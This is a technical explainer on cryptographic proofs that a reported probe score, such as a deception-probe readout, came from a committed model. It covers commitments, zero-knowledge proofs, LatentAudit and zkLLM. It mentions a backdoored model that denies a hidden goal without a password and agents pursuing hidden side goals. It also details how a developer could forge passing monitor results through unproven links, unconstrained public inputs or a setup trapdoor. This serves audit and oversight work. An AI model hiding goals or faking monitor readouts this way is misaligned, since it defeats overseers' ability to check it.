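# Cryptographic proof that reported probe readouts came from the committed model

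## What must be proved when a developer reports a probe score

A large language model turns text into lists of numbers and transforms them layer by layer until the last layer predicts the next word. A probe is a small classifier that takes one of the intermediate lists and returns a score for some property, such as whether the model's latest statement is a lie. Anyone who holds the model can run a probe with almost no extra computation, but everyone else has to trust the score they report. Cryptography lets the developer publish a proof with the score, which an outsider can check without seeing the model.

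Researchers want such scores because a model's visible text sometimes shows no sign of what they are looking for. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), by the deception team at the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a model that the team trained to use the word "incidentally" when answering physics questions, and to deny having any such goal unless the questioner gave a password. Someone who reads only the transcripts may find nothing wrong with the denial, but the model's internal numbers could still reveal that it is false.

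A developer may report that its deception probe returned a low score on a worrying prompt. To recompute the score, an auditor would need the model's weights, the billions of trained numbers that define it, but the developer keeps them confidential. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes the same conflict in law, which demands auditability even though the transparency it calls for would expose proprietary models and private data. Without the weights, the auditor can't tell whether the reported score came from the developer's model, came from a smaller one, or was made up. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) calls the missing guarantee computational integrity, which addresses the complaint "I don't trust that Output = Program (Input)".

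### Activations and linear probes

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token it keeps a vector, and each layer updates that vector. The activation is the vector at one given layer and token position, and a forward pass is one complete run through the layers. A linear probe maps an activation h to a score by

s = w·h + b

where w is a list of numbers as long as h, the dot stands for multiplying entry by entry and adding up, and b is a constant offset. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the idea as a way to study what the individual layers of a network contribute. For deception, researchers usually fit w and b by logistic regression on examples with the labels "honest" and "deceptive". Logistic regression also passes s through a fixed curve to turn it into a probability, but anyone can do that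 step alone, so a proof can stop at s.

The layer and the position matter as much as w does. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) trained a separate probe for each layer, always at the last token of the response. In a model with one billion parameters, the best probe was at layer 8 of 26. That probe would also return a number if applied to layer 20, but the number would not be meaningful.

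Some recent probes also compute more than a single dot product. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) got their best results from a small transformer that reads activations from six layers and many tokens. On SHADE-Arena, a set of tasks in which an AI agent pursues a hidden side goal, their probes reached an AUROC of 98.7%, against 97.7% for the strongest monitor that saw only the agent's actions. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad step scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.) They often append a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", fill in the answer "Yes." and then "No.", and report the difference between the two scores. One published number can therefore depend on two forward passes and a dozen activations for each token, and a proof would have to cover them all. The simplest case is a linear probe at one layer and one position,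 and everything below can be built up from it. Whether a probe tracks deception at all is a separate question, and *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives some reason for doubt.

### A model small enough to check by hand

Take a "model" with a single layer and four weights, arranged in the rows (1, 3) and (2, −1). The input is x = (2, 1). The layer multiplies each row with the input, which gives 1·2 + 3·1 = 5 and 2·2 − 1·1 = 3. It then applies ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Both results are positive, so the activation is h = (5, 3). With the probe w = (0.5, −0.25) and b = 0.1 the score is

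0.5·5 − 0.25·3 + 0.1 = 1.85.

The developer reports 1.85. The auditor knows the input and the probe but none of the four weights, and can verify very little from the score alone. If the developer had run the model on (1, 1) instead, the activation would have been (4, 1) and the score would still have been 1.85.

### Commitments

The auditor first needs the weights to stay fixed. A commitment is a short string that the developer publishes and that fixes some hidden data. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, write it as com = Commit(m; ρ), where m is the data and ρ is a random number that the developer draws and keeps. The commitment must be hiding, meaning that com leaks nothing about m, and binding, meaning that nobody can feasibly open the same com to two different values of m. In their example, an insurance company passes an audit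 with one model and wants to decide claims with another. A published commitment prevents this if the company must also prove that its later decisions came from the committed model.

The simplest construction uses a hash function, which maps data of any length to a short string so that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. *IMMACULATE* (2026) gives the formula c = Hash(m‖r), which means joining the data m to a random string r and hashing the result. If the developer hashed the four toy weights without r, an auditor could work out what they were. At eight bits per weight, there are about 4.3 billion possible sets of four, few enough to hash on an ordinary computer and compare with c.

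To open a single hash, the developer has to reveal all of m. A Merkle tree lets the developer reveal only part of it. The developer hashes each of the four weights, hashes the results in pairs, and hashes the two pair-hashes into one root, which is the commitment. To open the weight 3, the developer sends that weight, the hash of its neighbour and the hash of the other pair, and the auditor recomputes the path to the root. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) explains that this proves the value at one position without revealing the other entries. For a billion entries, the path is only about 30 hashes long. The guessing problem recurs for individual leaves, though, and *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a design for proving the responses of commercial models, mixes a separate random salt into every leaf.

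Most of the proof systems for large models rely on polynomial commitments instead, because a proof about billions of weights cannot afford to open them one by one. Read the four toy weights as the values of a function at the corners of a square: 1 at (0, 0), 3 at (1, 0), 2 at (0, 1) and −1 at (1, 1). Exactly one polynomial of degree at most one in each variable passes through these values:

T(X, Y) = 1 + 2X + Y − 5XY.

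The developer commits to the table T. The auditor picks a random point, say (4, 7), and the developer answers −124 and proves that this is the committed polynomial's value there. If the developer had quietly changed the last weight from −1 to 1, the polynomial would be 1 + 2X + Y − 3XY and its value at that point would be −68. Two different tables almost never agree at a random point, so one evaluation is enough to check the entire table. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a system for proving the results of evaluations on a secret model, uses numbers of about 255 bits, which makes the chance that two different tables of 2ⁿ entries agree at a random point at most n divided by roughly 2²⁵⁵.

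Polynomial commitments do not automatically hide the weights. Liang and colleagues point out that their basic version computes each commitment as a fixed function of a row of weights, so an auditor who guesses a row could confirm the guess by recomputing its commitment. Adding a random term to each row prevents this.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A commitment shows only that the weights have not changed. The developer must also prove that those weights produced the score, without revealing them. In a zero-knowledge proof, the developer is the prover and the auditor is the verifier. Both know the statement being proved, but only the prover knows the witness, the secret data that makes the statement true. In the toy case, the statement is that the four weights behind a given commitment, run on the input (2, 1) with a given probe, yield a score of 1.85. The witness consists of the weights, the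 randomness used in the commitment and the activation (5, 3).

Such a proof must have three properties. Completeness means an honest developer can always convince the auditor of a true statement. Soundness means the auditor accepts a false statement only with negligible probability. Liang and colleagues calculate about 127 bits of security for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, or odds of roughly one in 2¹²⁷. Zero knowledge means the auditor learns nothing beyond the truth of the statement.

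The auditor needs proof that the developer *has* weights that match the commitment and give the reported score, because binding makes it infeasible to hold more than one matching set. Proof that such weights *exist* would be worthless. With a perfectly hiding commitment, any set of weights could have produced the published string under some choice of randomness, so matching weights exist for almost any score. Luck and colleagues therefore require knowledge soundness, which means that if the auditor accepts, the prover possesses a valid witness.

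A zero-knowledge proof does not hide the score, because the score is part of the public statement. Each linear score gives the auditor one equation about h. In the toy case, a second probe with w = (1, 1) and b = 0 returns 8, and the auditor can solve for h = (5, 3) from the scores 1.85 and 8. A real activation has thousands of entries, so a handful of scores reveals little, but a developer who answers thousands of different linear probes on the same activation reveals all of it, even if every proof remains secure.

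The proof is convincing in large part because the prover cannot predict the random challenges, such as the point (4, 7) above. Instead of getting the challenges from a live auditor, the prover can derive them by hashing everything it has sent so far, a method called the Fiat–Shamir transform. The proof then becomes a file that anyone can check later.

The label "zero-knowledge" is not always reliable. Allen and colleagues note that people in the cryptocurrency world often apply it to proofs that are merely succinct, meaning short and quick to check. *Sable* (2026), a proof system for language models with public weights, produces proofs that are sound but not zero-knowledge, because they reveal parts of the computation at the positions the verifier queries. A company that used it to serve a closed model would gradually reveal that model, so the developer would object to such a proof even though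 an auditor might be content with it.

### Fixed-point arithmetic

Models compute with floating-point arithmetic, which rounds at every step, and this rounding is hard to express efficiently as equations. Proof systems work with integers modulo a large prime p. The usual solution is fixed-point arithmetic, which multiplies every real number by a public scale and keeps the integer part. Liang and colleagues define the encoding as ⌊s·x⌋ mod p, where s here is the scale and the brackets mean rounding down.

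With a scale of 256 the toy probe (0.5, −0.25) becomes (128, −64). The offset 0.1 becomes 25.6, which rounds to 26. The score is then

128·5 − 64·3 + 26 = 474

and 474 divided by 256 is 1.8516, against the true 1.85. Round down instead, as the formula of Liang and colleagues prescribes, and the offset becomes 25, the total 473 and the score 1.8477. Both are honest answers. A proof of one would fail as a proof of the other, so the rounding rule has to be part of the public statement.

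Negative numbers wrap around in modular arithmetic. Modulo 10,007, a much smaller prime than proof systems normally use, −64 becomes 9,943, and 128·5 + 9,943·3 + 26 = 30,495 leaves the remainder 474, the same result as ordinary arithmetic. But wrapping can also turn an intermediate value that has grown too large into a small, plausible one. Proof systems use range checks to prevent this. *Sable*'s soundness theorem, for instance, assumes that every committed weight lies between −127 and 127. Anyone can confirm that if the weights are open, but a closed model would need an additional proof.

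ReLU is also a problem, because checking whether a number is negative is not a polynomial operation. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) describes the standard remedy, a lookup argument, in which the prover shows that each pair of input and output appears in a public table of correct pairs. The prover must not supply the table at proving time, because a developer who can choose the table can choose what the function does. In *Sable*, the model's publisher releases a digest of every constant outside the weights, including lookup tables and scaling shifts, alongside the weight commitment.

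The proof therefore usually concerns an integer copy of the model rather than the model customers use. Song regards this as a basic defect. The two models' outputs can diverge on long inputs, and an honest provider may then be unable to prove the output it produced. He proposes instead to check samples of the original floating-point computation against error bounds that follow from the rounding. For a probe, how much the difference matters depends on how close the score is to the threshold. A score of 1.8516 in place of 1.85 doesn't change the verdict at a threshold of 1, but it does at 1.851.

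### The relation and its five links

Cryptographers call the condition that ties a statement to its witness a relation. For a probe readout the two sides look like this.

The public information is the architecture, the weight commitment C, the layer ℓ and token position t, the input x or a commitment to it, the probe (w, b) or a commitment to it, the numerical rules, and the score s.

The **secret** values are the weights W, the randomness that opens C, and all activations, including h. If the input or the probe is available only as a commitment, its contents are also secret.

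The proof must then establish that

1. W opens C;
2. h is the vector that the architecture with weights W computes from x at layer ℓ and position t;
3. s = w·h + b under the stated numerical rules.

Nearly all of the work is in the second condition, proving the forward pass up to layer ℓ. Published systems tend to prove the relation in separate pieces, and a piece can be sound even when nothing connects it to the next. It is therefore more useful to check five links separately: the weights, the input, the activation, the probe and the score. If the auditor of the toy model raises an alarm at any score above 1, a developer who wants to avoid the alarm can do so when any one of these links is left unproved.

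| Link | What the proof must fix | What a developer could do if it is open | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The computation uses the committed weights | Replace the row (1, 3) by (1, 1), so that h = (3, 3) | 0.85 |
| Input | The computation starts from the agreed input | Run the model on (1, 0), so that h = (1, 2) | 0.10 |
| Activation | h is what those weights produce at that layer and position | Make up h = (1, 3) | −0.15 |
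| Probe | The function is the agreed probe | Use (0.25, −0.25) in place of (0.5, −0.25) | 0.60 |
| Score | The reported number is the probe's output on h | Write down any number | 0.40 |

The activation link is the easiest to lose. A developer could give one valid proof that the model ran correctly on x and another that the probe returns −0.15 on some hidden vector. Unless both proofs refer to the same commitment to the hidden vector h, the auditor learns nothing about the probe's score on this model. Liang and colleagues handle this within their system by constraining each operation's output to equal the next operation's input.

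Order also matters, because a developer who chooses the probe after seeing h can get any score it likes. For h = (5, 3), it can find a w and b that produce any number. The same problem arises if the developer picks the weights after learning the test. In Liang and colleagues' scheme, the auditor names the quantity to measure, the developer then commits to the weights, and the auditor chooses the inputs only after that. The quantities they list are computed from the model's outputs: prediction loss, a fairness gap, and a safety score over the final layer's raw predictions. A mid-layer probe would fit the same scheme in principle. However, their timings are sums of benchmarks for single operations on synthetic numbers, so they have not yet shown a complete proof for a real model.

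### A close relative: proving a reward model's score

The closest published work to a proved probe readout may be *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026), which builds proofs for the grades that reward models produce. Reward models are language models that grade other models' answers, and developers use the grades in training. *VRMaaS* tests its proofs on models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The grade is the dot product of a weight vector and the last token's activation after the final layer, which makes it a linear probe without an offset, except that the weights are part of the model.

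Liao and colleagues state explicitly that linking the score to the committed weights takes two checks, one that a value belongs to the published commitment and another that the computation used that value. The activation, probe and score links also hold, because the proof covers every layer and ends with the final dot product. The input link holds only in part. The proof begins from the vectors that enter the first layer, so it does not cover turning text into tokens, turning tokens into vectors, or determining which token is last. An auditor would have to secure those steps in some other way before concluding that the score belongs to a particular prompt. Secrecy is also incomplete, since the auditor sees certain values computed from the weights with every request, though never the weights themselves.

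When comparing pairs of answers, the integer copy agreed with the original reward model in 93.5 to 99% of cases. At the lower end, it ranked about one pair in fifteen differently. This error is not negligible for an audit that depends on a threshold, and a sound cryptographic proof does not remove it.

Liao and colleagues also took an ordinary proof of inference, wrapped it for checking on a blockchain, and swapped the details around it in six ways, including the request it belonged to and the numerical configuration. The proof remained valid every time because the public statement did not include those details. Their own version, which rejected all the swaps, includes identifiers for the request, the numerical configuration and the checking software. They derive the request identifier from digests of the prompt and response and a one-time number. The public statement for a probe readout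 needs the same fields. Without the one-time number, a developer could answer a request for a fresh readout by reusing an old proof for the same prompt.

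## Proving only the probe's arithmetic: LatentAudit

The last condition in the relation above, that the score is the probe's output on h, takes the least computation to prove. LatentAudit, a monitor for language models that appeared in April 2026, uses a zero-knowledge proof for this step but not for the forward pass.

LatentAudit deals with retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents and a language model answers from them. The model may still make claims the documents don't support. LatentAudit tries to detect these claims from the model's activations, without using a second model to judge the answer.

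### How the monitor scores an answer

LatentAudit reads one layer in the middle of the model (layer 16 in the Llama models, 14 in Qwen and 15 in Mistral). It averages the activations of the eight answer tokens with the highest TF-IDF weight into a single vector h̄. TF-IDF favours words that are frequent in one text and rare elsewhere.

The documents take a different route. The retriever, the component that does the looking up, already represents them as a vector. A linear map with an offset, which the LatentAudit team fitted on example data, carries that vector into the space of the model's activations. Call the result e. The score is the Mahalanobis distance between the two vectors,

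D = √((h̄ − e)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h̄ − e)),

and the answer passes if D is at most a threshold τ. The covariance matrix Σ records how much the activations normally vary in each direction, and its inverse Σ⁻¹ makes a gap count for more where they normally vary little. Suppose that h̄ − e = (2, 1), that the first coordinate has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 0.25, and that the two are uncorrelated. Then D² = 4/4 + 1/0.25 = 5, and the smaller gap contributes four fifths of it. This is still a probe in the sense used here, but a quadratic one, and part of it (the vector e) changes with every set of documents.

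The team calibrated the monitor on 10% of the data and evaluated it on the rest. In one example, the answer is that a therapy reduces mortality. The distance is 3.2 when the retrieved abstract reports a significant reduction and 7.8 when it reports no effect, with a threshold of about 5.4.

On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions with the matching abstracts, LatentAudit reached an AUROC of 0.942 with Llama-3-8B, and between 0.925 and 0.948 across five model families. Using the last token instead of the average of eight lowered the Llama-3-8B score to 0.884. GPT-4o scored 0.948 when judging the same answers but took 5.3 seconds per answer, while LatentAudit added 0.77 milliseconds.

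These are good results for such a simple rule, but the test cases are artificial. For the stress test, the team swapped a name or other entity in a correct answer, or replaced the abstract with one on a similar topic. GPT-4o's score is identical for all five model families, as one would expect if the models were reading prepared answers instead of writing their own. *PARALLAX* (2026), a comparison of hallucination detectors, found a related problem in another medical benchmark, MedHallu, where GPT-4 had generated the answer pairs in a way that made one method's signal track surface agreement between texts instead of hallucination. LatentAudit's negatives could have a similar flaw. The size of the calibration set is also unclear. One experiment reports 200 calibration and 1,800 evaluation cases, but that total of 2,000 matches neither the 800 PubMedQA questions in the data description nor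 their 3,200 variants (four per question).

### What the circuit checks

A circuit expresses the relation between the public statement x and the witness w as constraints on numbers, written C(x, w) = 0 in Consensys Diligence's *Endeavors into the zero-knowledge Halo2 proving system* (2023). This formula doesn't specify where w came from, so if the origin matters, the circuit has to include constraints on it.

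LatentAudit's public values are the threshold τ, a "trace hash" and an identifier for the audit. The secret values are h̄, e and Σ⁻¹, all in fixed-point form. The circuit, as the team describes it, then amounts to two constraints:

1. D is the Mahalanobis distance computed from h̄, e and Σ⁻¹;
2. D ≤ τ.

(A circuit would normally compare D² with τ² to avoid the square root.) Neither constraint includes the model's weights, the prompt, the answer or the documents. The proof therefore shows only that the prover knows three objects that satisfy the inequality.

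In the toy example, the activation h = (3.5, 0) also yields 1.85, because 0.5·3.5 + 0.1 = 1.85, so a proof of the probe's arithmetic alone can't distinguish it from the true activation (5, 3). LatentAudit's circuit constrains the developer even less, since the developer also chooses e and Σ⁻¹. Even without a language model, a developer could produce a passing proof by setting both h̄ and e to zero, which makes the distance zero for any matrix, so the answer passes at any threshold.

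The cryptography works here. Groth16, the proof system that LatentAudit names, is knowledge sound, so the developer does have the three secret objects, but they don't have to be activations from any model.

LatentAudit leaves three of the five links unproven: weights, input and activation. The probe link holds for the threshold but not for the vector and matrix used to compute the distance. The score link holds only partly, because D isn't among the public values. An auditor learns that some distance is at or below τ, but not what it is. The circuit also cannot prove a rejection, so a developer can hide a bad result by not producing a proof, and an auditor would have to treat a missing proof as a failure.

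The gap matters most for closed models, where a proof would be useful because an auditor can't rerun the monitor. The team tested LatentAudit on open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, where an auditor can. For closed models, the team suggests running a smaller open model over the closed model's output and reading the smaller model's activations. That may well catch unsupported answers, but an auditor who wants to know what happened inside the committed model would get a score for a different one.

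The LatentAudit team claims only that the zero-knowledge layer certifies that the reported score "was computed correctly". They write that it does not show that the signal is good and does not replace testing the monitor. They are right about both limits, but the claim of correct computation needs a qualification, because the circuit they describe certifies it only from whatever vectors the prover supplied. They also note that the monitor checks an answer against the retrieved documents and not against the truth, so a poisoned document leads to a false answer that passes. They propose tying the documents to trusted signatures before the audit begins, which also happens outside the proof.

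### The trace hash

The trace hash is part of the public statement, and its name suggests a hash of the record of the model's run. But it appears in neither of the two constraints, so it does not supply the missing connection.

Veridise's *Unconstrained Inputs*, part of the manual for a tool that finds bugs in zero-knowledge code, explains that if a circuit never uses one of its public inputs, an attacker may be able to take a valid proof, change that input and present the result as a new proof. In Groth16, the verifier raises a fixed element for each public input to the power of that input, then multiplies the results into the equation it checks. If no constraint mentions an input, its fixed element is the identity, so every value gives the same result. Someone could then attach an old LatentAudit proof to any run by writing a new trace hash next to it.

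Some proof systems add a dummy constraint for every public input, which prevents anyone from relabeling a finished proof, as Veridise also notes. But the developer still chooses the label when generating the proof, and can put the hash of an honest run beside an invented h̄. The hash can then help detect whether someone has submitted the same proof twice, but it carries no information about the activation.

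A stronger circuit would compute the hash of the secret h̄ and require it to equal the public one. This would prevent the developer from adjusting h̄ after learning what the audit would test, provided it had to publish the hash first. It still wouldn't show that h̄ came from the model, since a developer can hash (3.5, 0) as easily as (5, 3). Showing that also requires a proof of the forward pass, which zkLLM and similar systems supply, and both parts of the proof must refer to the same commitment to the activation. For LatentAudit, the joined proof would have to cover eight activations instead of one, the choice of the eight tokens, and the averaging. It would also have to cover the retriever's encoding of the documents and the linear map, unless the auditor recomputed those openly.

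The joined proof would also be far larger. The first 16 layers of Llama-3-8B hold roughly 3.5 billion weights, and each is used in one multiplication per token. Computing D takes about 17 million multiplications, or half a percent of what those layers do for a single token. A linear probe's share is smaller still. If w is public, the score is a weighted sum with known coefficients, which Groth16 handles without any multiplication constraints.

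### Rounding at the threshold

LatentAudit multiplies every number by 2ᵏ and rounds to the nearest integer. The team tried three values of k.

| Bits after the point (k) | AUROC kept | Proving time | Cost of checking on Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.4% | 4.2 ms | 420,000 gas |
| 16 | 99.8% | 11.9 ms | 580,000 gas |
| 32 | 100% | 48.7 ms | 1.2 million gas |

(Gas is the unit in which the Ethereum blockchain charges for computation. LatentAudit places the check in a program on the blockchain, so that anyone can see the outcome.)

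The team chose 16 bits, which loses almost nothing. The 8-bit entry probably mixes two units. The table gives the loss as 11.8%, which matches a fall in AUROC from 0.942 to 0.824 but not a fall to 82.4% of the original. If so, 8 bits kept about 87% of the AUROC.

AUROC is also not quite the right measure, because a rounding error can leave the ranking of the cases intact and still push a borderline distance across τ. LatentAudit therefore lowers the threshold in the circuit by a safety margin of about 0.04, so that errors lead to false rejections rather than false passes. The paper derives a worst-case bound that grows with the length of the vectors, but the 0.04 is only the largest shift observed in its own data. That is fairly reassuring if the developer is honest, but it is a weaker guarantee against a developer who looks for inputs on which the rounding helps.

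### Figures that do not fit together

The reported proving time of 11.9 milliseconds seems too short for the circuit. Activations in Llama-3-8B have 4,096 entries, so Σ⁻¹ has 4,096², or about 16.8 million, and LatentAudit lists the whole matrix among the secrets. *On the Size of Pairing-based Non-interactive Arguments*, which introduced Groth16, states that the prover performs m + 3n − ℓ exponentiations, a slow operation on an elliptic curve. Here m is the number of values in the circuit, n the number of multiplications and ℓ the number of public values. Multiplying each secret entry by another secret number takes 16.8 million multiplications. The entries and their products bring m to about 33.6 million, so the prover needs roughly 84 million exponentiations. The matrix is symmetric, so a careful programmer could halve this to 42 million, but finishing in 11.9 milliseconds would still require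 3.5 billion exponentiations a second.

Provers do these in large batches, which is much faster than one at a time but still far too slow to match LatentAudit's figure. In *Sisu* (2024), a design for a bridge between blockchains, a single batch of 2²⁴ (again 16.8 million) took 3.6 seconds on a GeForce 1080, an old graphics card. That is 300 times LatentAudit's figure for the entire proof, and a Groth16 proof needs several batches. Newer cards are far faster, but the GPU prover in *Performance Bottlenecks in Computing ZK Proofs on a GPU* (2026) could handle at most 2²⁵ constraints because of limited memory, and a circuit with the full matrix would come close to that limit.

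The numbers could be consistent if the circuit differs from the one the team describes. Σ might be diagonal in the circuit, which would leave 4,096 entries. The circuit might instead use a compressed form of Σ with far fewer numbers. This would lose nothing, because the team estimated Σ from a few hundred examples at most, too few to determine a full matrix of this size. Or Σ⁻¹ might be public and built into the circuit, which would leave only about 4,096 multiplications. Making the matrix public would also remove one of the developer's free choices, though it would reveal some statistics of the model's activations.

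The gas figures for checking the proof raise similar doubts. A Groth16 proof consists of three group elements, and the verifier's work depends on the number of public inputs, not on the secret part. LatentAudit has three public inputs at 8, 16 and 32 bits, so the gas should be the same for each, but it nearly triples. The reported 580,000 gas also looks high. *EIP-1108* (Salazar Cardozo and Williamson, 2018) proposed lower gas charges for the operations involved, and Ethereum's current specification uses its figure of 6,000 gas for a curve multiplication. Under these charges, the cryptographic part of a check with three public inputs uses about 200,000 gas. Under the old charges it would have used about 541,500, which is much closer to LatentAudit's figure. The team may therefore have used an outdated list of charges, although other parts of the on-chain program could account for some of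 the difference.

LatentAudit's discussion of deployment gives the cost per query as $0.0006 without a proof and $0.0017 with a proof checked on Arbitrum, a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum. An appendix gives the cost of one check on Arbitrum as $1.09, about 640 times the $0.0017 figure. The figures would agree if a thousand queries shared each check, since that would add about $0.0011 to the $0.0006 for each query. The discrepancy could also come from a thousandfold error. Even at $1.09 per check, the cost would be trivial for an audit with a few hundred proofs, but it would be prohibitive for a monitor that runs on every answer.

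LatentAudit's choice of proof system is also unclear. LatentAudit pairs Groth16 with EZKL, a tool that turns machine-learning models into circuits. According to EZKL's documentation, the tool runs on a modified version of Halo2, a different proof system, with others to be added. A post that EZKL's lead developer wrote with Gănescu and Morton also describes the output as Halo2 circuits.

The difference affects what an auditor has to trust. Groth16 requires a setup for each circuit, which produces a secret trapdoor. Anyone who holds the trapdoor can generate convincing proofs without a witness. If the developer ran the setup alone and kept the trapdoor, it could prove false statements even if the circuit checked every link. An auditor would have to take part in the setup or rely on a group of independent parties to run it. The common version of Halo2, which EZKL uses, also depends on a setup,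 but one setup can serve many circuits, so a developer can use the result of a large public ceremony.

Reading the code would settle most of these questions. The team describes a Python package with separate modules for rounding, assembling the witness, and making and checking proofs, as well as the on-chain verifier. There seems to be no public copy of it, and no independent replication of either the monitor or the proof. In *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) also look inside the model for signs of unsupported answers, but they use a different method and don't test LatentAudit. Until someone else runs the system, its accuracy is a single team's result on constructed cases, and the 12 milliseconds shouldn't go into any estimate of how long a proved probe readout takes.

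## Proving the forward pass on committed weights: zkLLM

The developer has to prove the forward pass to establish the activation link that LatentAudit leaves unproven. Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) presented *zkLLM*, which they believe was the first zero-knowledge proof system designed for large language models. It handles models with up to 13 billion parameters. Most provers for large models rely mainly on the sumcheck protocol, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026).

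Sun and colleagues imagine an official who sends prompts to a company's model to see whether it produces illegal text, and wants proof that the answers came from that model. zkLLM therefore proves outputs, not probe scores, but the same method could prove the computation up to a middle layer and then the probe's score on that layer's activations.

### The weight commitment

The developer commits to the weights once, before any audit. zkLLM uses a polynomial commitment called Hyrax, in which the developer arranges the weights in a grid and publishes one point on an elliptic curve for each row. Unlike Groth16, Hyrax needs no setup with a secret trapdoor.

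For Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, the commitment took 531 seconds to compute and was 8 MB. The developer can reuse it for every later proof.

### Matrix products and the sumcheck protocol

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication. For example, multiplying a matrix A of activations, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), by a matrix B of weights, with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), gives a matrix C with rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Like the four toy weights earlier, the entries of each matrix can be treated as the values of a polynomial at the corners of a square. Here the first coordinate selects the row and the second selects the column.

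The auditor sees none of the three matrices. It picks a random point, say (2, 3), and the developer claims that C's polynomial equals 100 there. This is true, since the polynomial's value at (2, 3) is

19·2 − 22·3 − 43·4 + 50·6 = 100.

Every entry of C is a row of A times a column of B, and the same rule holds away from the corners. "Row 2" of A is −1 times the first row plus 2 times the second, or (5, 6). "Column 3" of B is −2 times the first column plus 3 times the second, or (8, 10). So the claim about C is that a sum of two products, 5·8 + 6·10, equals 100.

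To prove the sum without listing its terms, the developer sends the polynomial

g(X) = (5 + X)(8 + 2X) = 40 + 18X + 2X².

The first factor equals 5 at X = 0 and 6 at X = 1, and the second equals 8 and 10 at the same points. The auditor checks that g(0) + g(1) = 40 + 60 = 100, then picks another random number, say 4, and computes g(4) = 144. The developer answers that A's polynomial is 9 at (2, 4) and B's is 16 at (4, 3), and the auditor checks that 9·16 = 144. This reduces the claim about the whole matrix product to two claims about single values. The developer proves the claim about B by opening the weight commitment. The claim about A concerns activations from the previous step of the model, so it becomes the starting point for the next check.

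Suppose the developer had changed the last entry of C from 50 to 51. The claim at (2, 3) would then be 106. The true g doesn't add up to that, so the developer has to send a different polynomial, for example 43 + 18X + 2X². It passes the first check because its values at 0 and 1 are 43 and 63, which add up to 106. But at 4 it equals 147, so the developer also has to lie about A or B. Two different polynomials of degree two agree at no more than two points, so the developer escapes only if the auditor happens to pick one of those points out of about 2²⁵⁵ numbers. Otherwise, each false claim requires another about an earlier step in the model, until one is about a committed or public value and the auditor catches it.

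Larger matrices take more rounds. The protocol uses one round for each binary digit of the index, so a sum over 4,096 terms takes 12 rounds, each of which halves the number of terms. Multiplying the activations of 2,048 tokens by a square matrix of width 4,096 takes about 34 billion multiplications. To prove the result, the developer combines the rows of one matrix and the columns of the other with random coefficients, which takes only about 25 million multiplications, and then runs the 12 rounds on what remains. These multiplications involve much larger numbers than the model's own, but matrix products are still not what makes the proofs slow.

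The version of sumcheck above is not zero-knowledge, because each polynomial gives the auditor equations that the hidden entries must satisfy. zkLLM uses variants of sumcheck that mask these polynomials with random ones.

### Non-linear functions and lookup tables

Sumcheck handles additions and multiplications. A model also uses exponentials, square roots and functions such as ReLU, which zkLLM handles with lookup arguments against public tables.

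Say the table contains 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the developer's secret list is (3, 1, 3, 0). Every entry of the list is in the table exactly when there are numbers m₀ to m₃ for which

1/(X+3) + 1/(X+1) + 1/(X+3) + 1/X = m₀/X + m₁/(X+1) + m₂/(X+2) + m₃/(X+3)

holds for every X. Here the right numbers are 1, 1, 0 and 2, which count how often each table entry occurs in the list. At X = 1, both sides equal 2. If the list contained a 5, the left side would have a term 1/(X+5), and no choice of counts could produce that on the right.

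The developer must commit to the list and the counts before the auditor picks a random X, because a developer who already knew X could cheat. For example, with a 5 in place of the second 3, the left side at X = 1 is 23/12, and the developer could match it by setting m₀ to 23/12 and the other counts to zero. (Fractions are ordinary numbers in arithmetic modulo a prime.) Both sides are sums, so sumcheck can verify them, along with a check that the developer computed the inverses correctly. Sun and colleagues call their version tlookup. A graphics card can compute all the inverses at once, whereas most earlier lookup arguments had to process their entries in sequence.

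For a function, the table holds pairs (x, y) of inputs and outputs. The auditor picks a random α, and both sides replace each pair by x + αy. With α = 10, the ReLU table for inputs from −2 to 3 becomes −2, −1, 0, 11, 22 and 33. The correct pair (−2, 0) becomes −2, which is in the table, but the false pair (−2, 2) fails because it becomes 18, which is not.

The main difficulty is the size of the tables. zkLLM uses fixed-point numbers with a scale of 2¹⁶. The product of two such numbers has a scale of 2³², so the developer has to divide it by 2¹⁶ and round. A single table covering both the rounding and ReLU would need about 4.3 billion rows. zkLLM instead splits each number into a quotient and a remainder and looks them up separately, in two tables of 65,536 rows each. The normalisation steps inside each layer also use two lookups, one to scale the number down and another for the inverse square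 root.

### Attention

Attention is the part of a layer in which each token draws on other tokens. The model computes a number for every pair of tokens, and a function called softmax turns each row of these numbers into positive shares that add up to one:

shareᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ)).

Each share depends on the entire row, so a lookup table would need an entry for every possible row. Sun and colleagues avoid this with a dedicated argument, zkAttn, which has two main ideas.

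zkLLM first removes the division. Subtracting the same number c from every entry of a row leaves the shares unchanged, and for one value of c the denominator becomes 1, so each share is just exp(zᵢ − c). For a row with entries 0 and ln 3, that value is ln 4, and the shares are 0.25 and 0.75. The developer doesn't have to prove how it found c, only that the shares add up to one. A wrong choice such as ln 2 would give 0.5 and 1.5, which add up to two.

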